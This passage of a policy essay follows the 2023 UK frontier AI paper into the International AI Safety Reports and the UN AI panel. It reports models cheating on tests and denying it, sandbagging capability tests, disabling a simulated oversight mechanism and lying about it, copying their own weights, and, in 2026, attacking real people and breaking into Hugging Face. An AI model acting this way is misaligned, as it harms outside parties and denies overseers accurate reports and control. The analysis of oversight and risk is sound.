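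The paper's argument about loss of control also depends on AI systems being disposed to act against human wishes, and the evidence on this changed in 2026. For the Trends Report, the Institute had searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for models planning to underperform on purpose, and found none. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The Institute had given its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker.

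Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The model was pursuing its assigned task rather than seeking power in the way the 2023 paper described. But its behaviour was unintended and had targets outside the laboratory, while the 2023 paper's only examples of unintended goals came from laboratory settings.

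The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design before resuming most of the paused tests around the start of October.

The Institute warns that its tests may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them and does not always build the best scaffold for each one. Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities, because a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it has not shown. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in one set of the Institute's cyber tests had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

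Even an accurate score measures only a model's ability, while harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well others defend themselves. In its work on persuasion, for example, the Institute found that larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation. But when it compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet, both groups came to believe more true information and less misinformation, to almost exactly the same extent. Other studies have found less reassuring results.

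This gap may be closing fastest in cybercrime. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. Only an investigation of the attack could establish how much AI helped, because that depends on what the attackers could have done without it.

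## The State of the Science report and the International AI Safety Report

In his speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak said he would propose a global panel of AI experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Countries and organisations attending the summit would nominate its members, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. A week later at Bletchley, the UK government's *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023) announced a more modest plan for a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the discussion paper's eight reviewers, would chair it.

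The nominated panel remained, but only in an advisory role. It comments on a text that Bengio and his writers control, whereas in the IPCC governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The writers were to summarise existing research within a "narrowly defined scope" and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. They had about six months, because the report was due before the next summit. Governments probably found this arrangement easy to accept because it committed them to very little.

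### How the report is made

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people wrote this latest full edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and companies and civil society organisations. The writers considered all the comments but did not have to accept them, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

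Britain has kept a large role in administering the report. The Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the Crown owns the publication. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), its page for the first full edition, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. Bengio has written that it was important to him that the government accepted the scientists' complete independence.

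### The editions so far

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out on 17 May 2024. It was the work of 75 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. According to the report, some experts expected AI progress to slow, while others expected it to be extremely rapid. The report found no strong evidence that AI models helped people obtain biological weapons, no substantial evidence that they could automate sophisticated cyber tasks, and no known method that gave strong assurance against harm.

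The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed on 29 January 2025, with 96 experts and an additional nominee from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It reported markedly better results in programming and scientific reasoning, and heavy investment in AI agents. The text was already out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model after writing stopped on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

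His team therefore began to publish shorter updates between editions. In the foreword to the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in October, Bengio wrote that the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication. The update covered new training techniques that let models reason step by step and work alone for longer. On 25 November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) released the Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during the year, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

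The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, with more than 100 experts. Three of its findings stand out:

- AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.
- Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
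- Testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised that they were in a test or found loopholes in it.

The 2026 edition was also the first with no American nominee on its advisory panel. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce had sat on the panel for both earlier reports. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version, without a public explanation. The 2026 panel has nominees from 29 nations, including China, and from the UN, the OECD and the EU (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

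The practical loss is smaller than it sounds, because nominating a panel member does not commit a government to endorsing the findings, as a disclaimer in the report makes clear. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. But most leading developers are American, so the US government's support would matter most if anyone wanted to act on the findings.

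### What came from the discussion paper

| | Discussion paper (2023) | Second full report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | To inform one summit | To inform policymakers over several years, at the request of the countries at Bletchley |
| Authorship | Unnamed; eight outside reviewers | Named independent writers, a panel of government nominees and many reviewers |
| Term for the technology | Frontier AI | General-purpose AI, with a focus on risks that arise "at the frontier" |
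| Classes of risk | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control | Malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control), systemic risks |
| Disagreement | Describes opposing views | Also lists evidence gaps by topic |
| Policy advice | More research and international cooperation; no regulation proposed | No specific recommendations |

The clearest trace of the paper is at the start of the interim report. Both introductions open with the same sentence, a prediction that a revolution in technology will change how people live, work and "relate to one another". That sentence is close to a well-known line by Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, so the match alone would be weak evidence that the interim report drew on the paper. But the next sentence is almost identical too. In the paper, AI "promises to transform" nearly every aspect of the economy and society, and in the interim report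 it "promises to transform" many aspects of them. Whoever drafted the interim report's introduction very likely consulted the paper or a text derived from it.

The scope is similar as well. The 2024 interim report uses the term "general-purpose AI" but focuses on systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, which is nearly the paper's definition of frontier AI. It also has a section on "cross-cutting" factors that make many risks worse, such as competitive pressure and poor understanding of how models work, and the paper has a comparable list.

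Paul Christiano, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, who had reviewed the 2023 paper with Bengio, became senior advisers to the interim report, and Narayanan and McDermid were still advisers in 2026. Gopal Ramchurn and Nicole Wheeler, who had both criticised the paper's focus on language models, also joined, Ramchurn as a senior adviser and Wheeler as a writer from 2025.

The paper excluded AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 as narrow systems. On this point, the later reports match the critics' view. Bengio's team counts a model as general-purpose if people can adapt it to many tasks within one field, and the 2026 report lists DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples. In 2024 and 2025, the team also classified bias as a malfunction, alongside loss of control, whereas the paper had classified it as a societal harm.

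The report's mandate and international membership come more from the Declaration than from the paper. In the chair's statement, the UK government presented the report as part of the signatories' commitment to a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks, and did not mention the paper. Bengio's team supplied most of the rest, including the long chapters on how to manage risk, which have no real counterpart in the paper.

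The reports have not entirely kept to the ban on policy advice. The interim report argued in its conclusion that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. This is about as close to policy advice as "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" came.

### How likely is loss of control?

The wording on loss of control shows how the assessment has changed since 2023. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, quotes the January 2025 wording and relies on the report for its account of expert opinion.

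| Document | Likelihood | Systems of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper, October 2023 | A real possibility to many experts, very unlikely to many others; "hypothetical and hotly disputed" | "early signs" of relevant capabilities, too weak to pose a significant risk |
| Interim report, May 2024 | Implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it is so severe | "broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities |
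| First full report, January 2025 | Implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk, "within the next several years" | "broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention | "early signs" of relevant capabilities, but not enough for loss of control |

The statements about the likelihood of loss of control have barely changed. "Low" became "modest" in 2025, and the 2026 report no longer presents experts who think loss of control likely as a separate group. These changes are not based on measurements. The interim report noted that there was no agreed method for assessing the likelihood, and the 2026 report still listed the lack of detailed threat models and estimates of uncertainty as a gap. Progress with AI agents is the more probable reason for the change from "low" to "modest".

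The evidence about how AI models behave has changed much more. In 2024 the argument relied on mathematical models of idealised agents, many of which would gather resources and avoid being switched off because this helps with almost any goal. Most of that work assumed that an agent's goal is chosen at random, but developers have considerable influence over what their AI models pursue, so it was unclear how far the results applied to real systems.

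By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments on real models. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server.

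These results are good evidence that such behaviour is possible, but weaker evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. The researchers set up the situations, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That may be why the reports came to express more concern about testing but stayed vague about likelihood.

"Loss of control" also has a narrower meaning in the 2026 report, whose section on it covers only AI systems that act to undermine human control. It leaves out the 2023 paper's other route, in which people gradually give control away, so the two documents' likelihood statements are not about quite the same thing. The 2026 report covers over-reliance on AI partly under risks to human autonomy, where there is better evidence. In one experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

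### Criticisms and replies

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only panel member whose dissent appears in the interim report. He found its tone "excessively negative" and feared it would make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He acknowledged the writers' statement that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable, but thought the language gave a different impression.

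A single dissent might suggest more agreement than there was, so the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". Excessive hedging seems a more serious problem. The report does not show how many experts hold each view on loss of control, or how strongly, so almost any later event would be compatible with it. The interim report's writers defended this approach by saying that a scientific consensus was still forming. In 2026 the team became more specific about capabilities, with scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, but it did not put a probability on loss of control.

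Critics also disagreed with the choice of subjects. Seoighe called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety, objected that the first full report dealt mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. Technical tests often miss hazards because they leave out the setting where people use a system, and a reliable system can still be unsafe. The 2026 edition partly addresses this objection with sections on institutional problems and on how society can withstand AI failures.

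Coverage of present harms grew and then shrank. After the interim report, Bengio said he wanted more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, and the 2025 edition had a section on each. In 2026 his team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. It reasoned that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, would cover the broader issues. This division of labour is reasonable, but because of it the report now gives less space to bias than the 2023 paper did.

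The team has largely conceded that its reports age quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published the First Key Update because of the pace of change. The updates helped, but the reports still age quickly. The 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025 and describes agents that lose track of their progress and fail on longer tasks. By the following summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

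Officials appear to read and cite the report, but it is unclear how much weight governments give it. The House of Lords Library used the 2025 edition to explain to peers how people might lose control of AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, which India showcased at its summit that month. Neither example shows that a government changed a policy because of the report.

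### The United Nations panel

The UN now has a body closer to the one Sunak proposed. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts from all regions. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, including human rights, culture, child safety and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report therefore includes much of what Bengio's team had dropped in February. Its findings informed the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which convened all 193 member states in Geneva that month, as described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

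The division of labour soon ended, however, because the UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (21 September 2026) summarises the panel's analysis of the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The International AI Safety Report had set out much the same conditions in February, and the 2023 paper had made a similar argument.

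The UN panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Bengio was blunter two days later, saying in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies building the most powerful systems had "no convincing technical solutions" to catastrophic risks.

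Bengio's double role makes it easier to keep the two bodies from contradicting each other. It also makes their agreement weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

The United States has also distanced itself from the UN process. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the country was absent from the launch of the Global Dialogue and stated its opposition at the Security Council. Microsoft and Meta still took part in the launch, and Meta encouraged other countries to follow the White House's AI plan.
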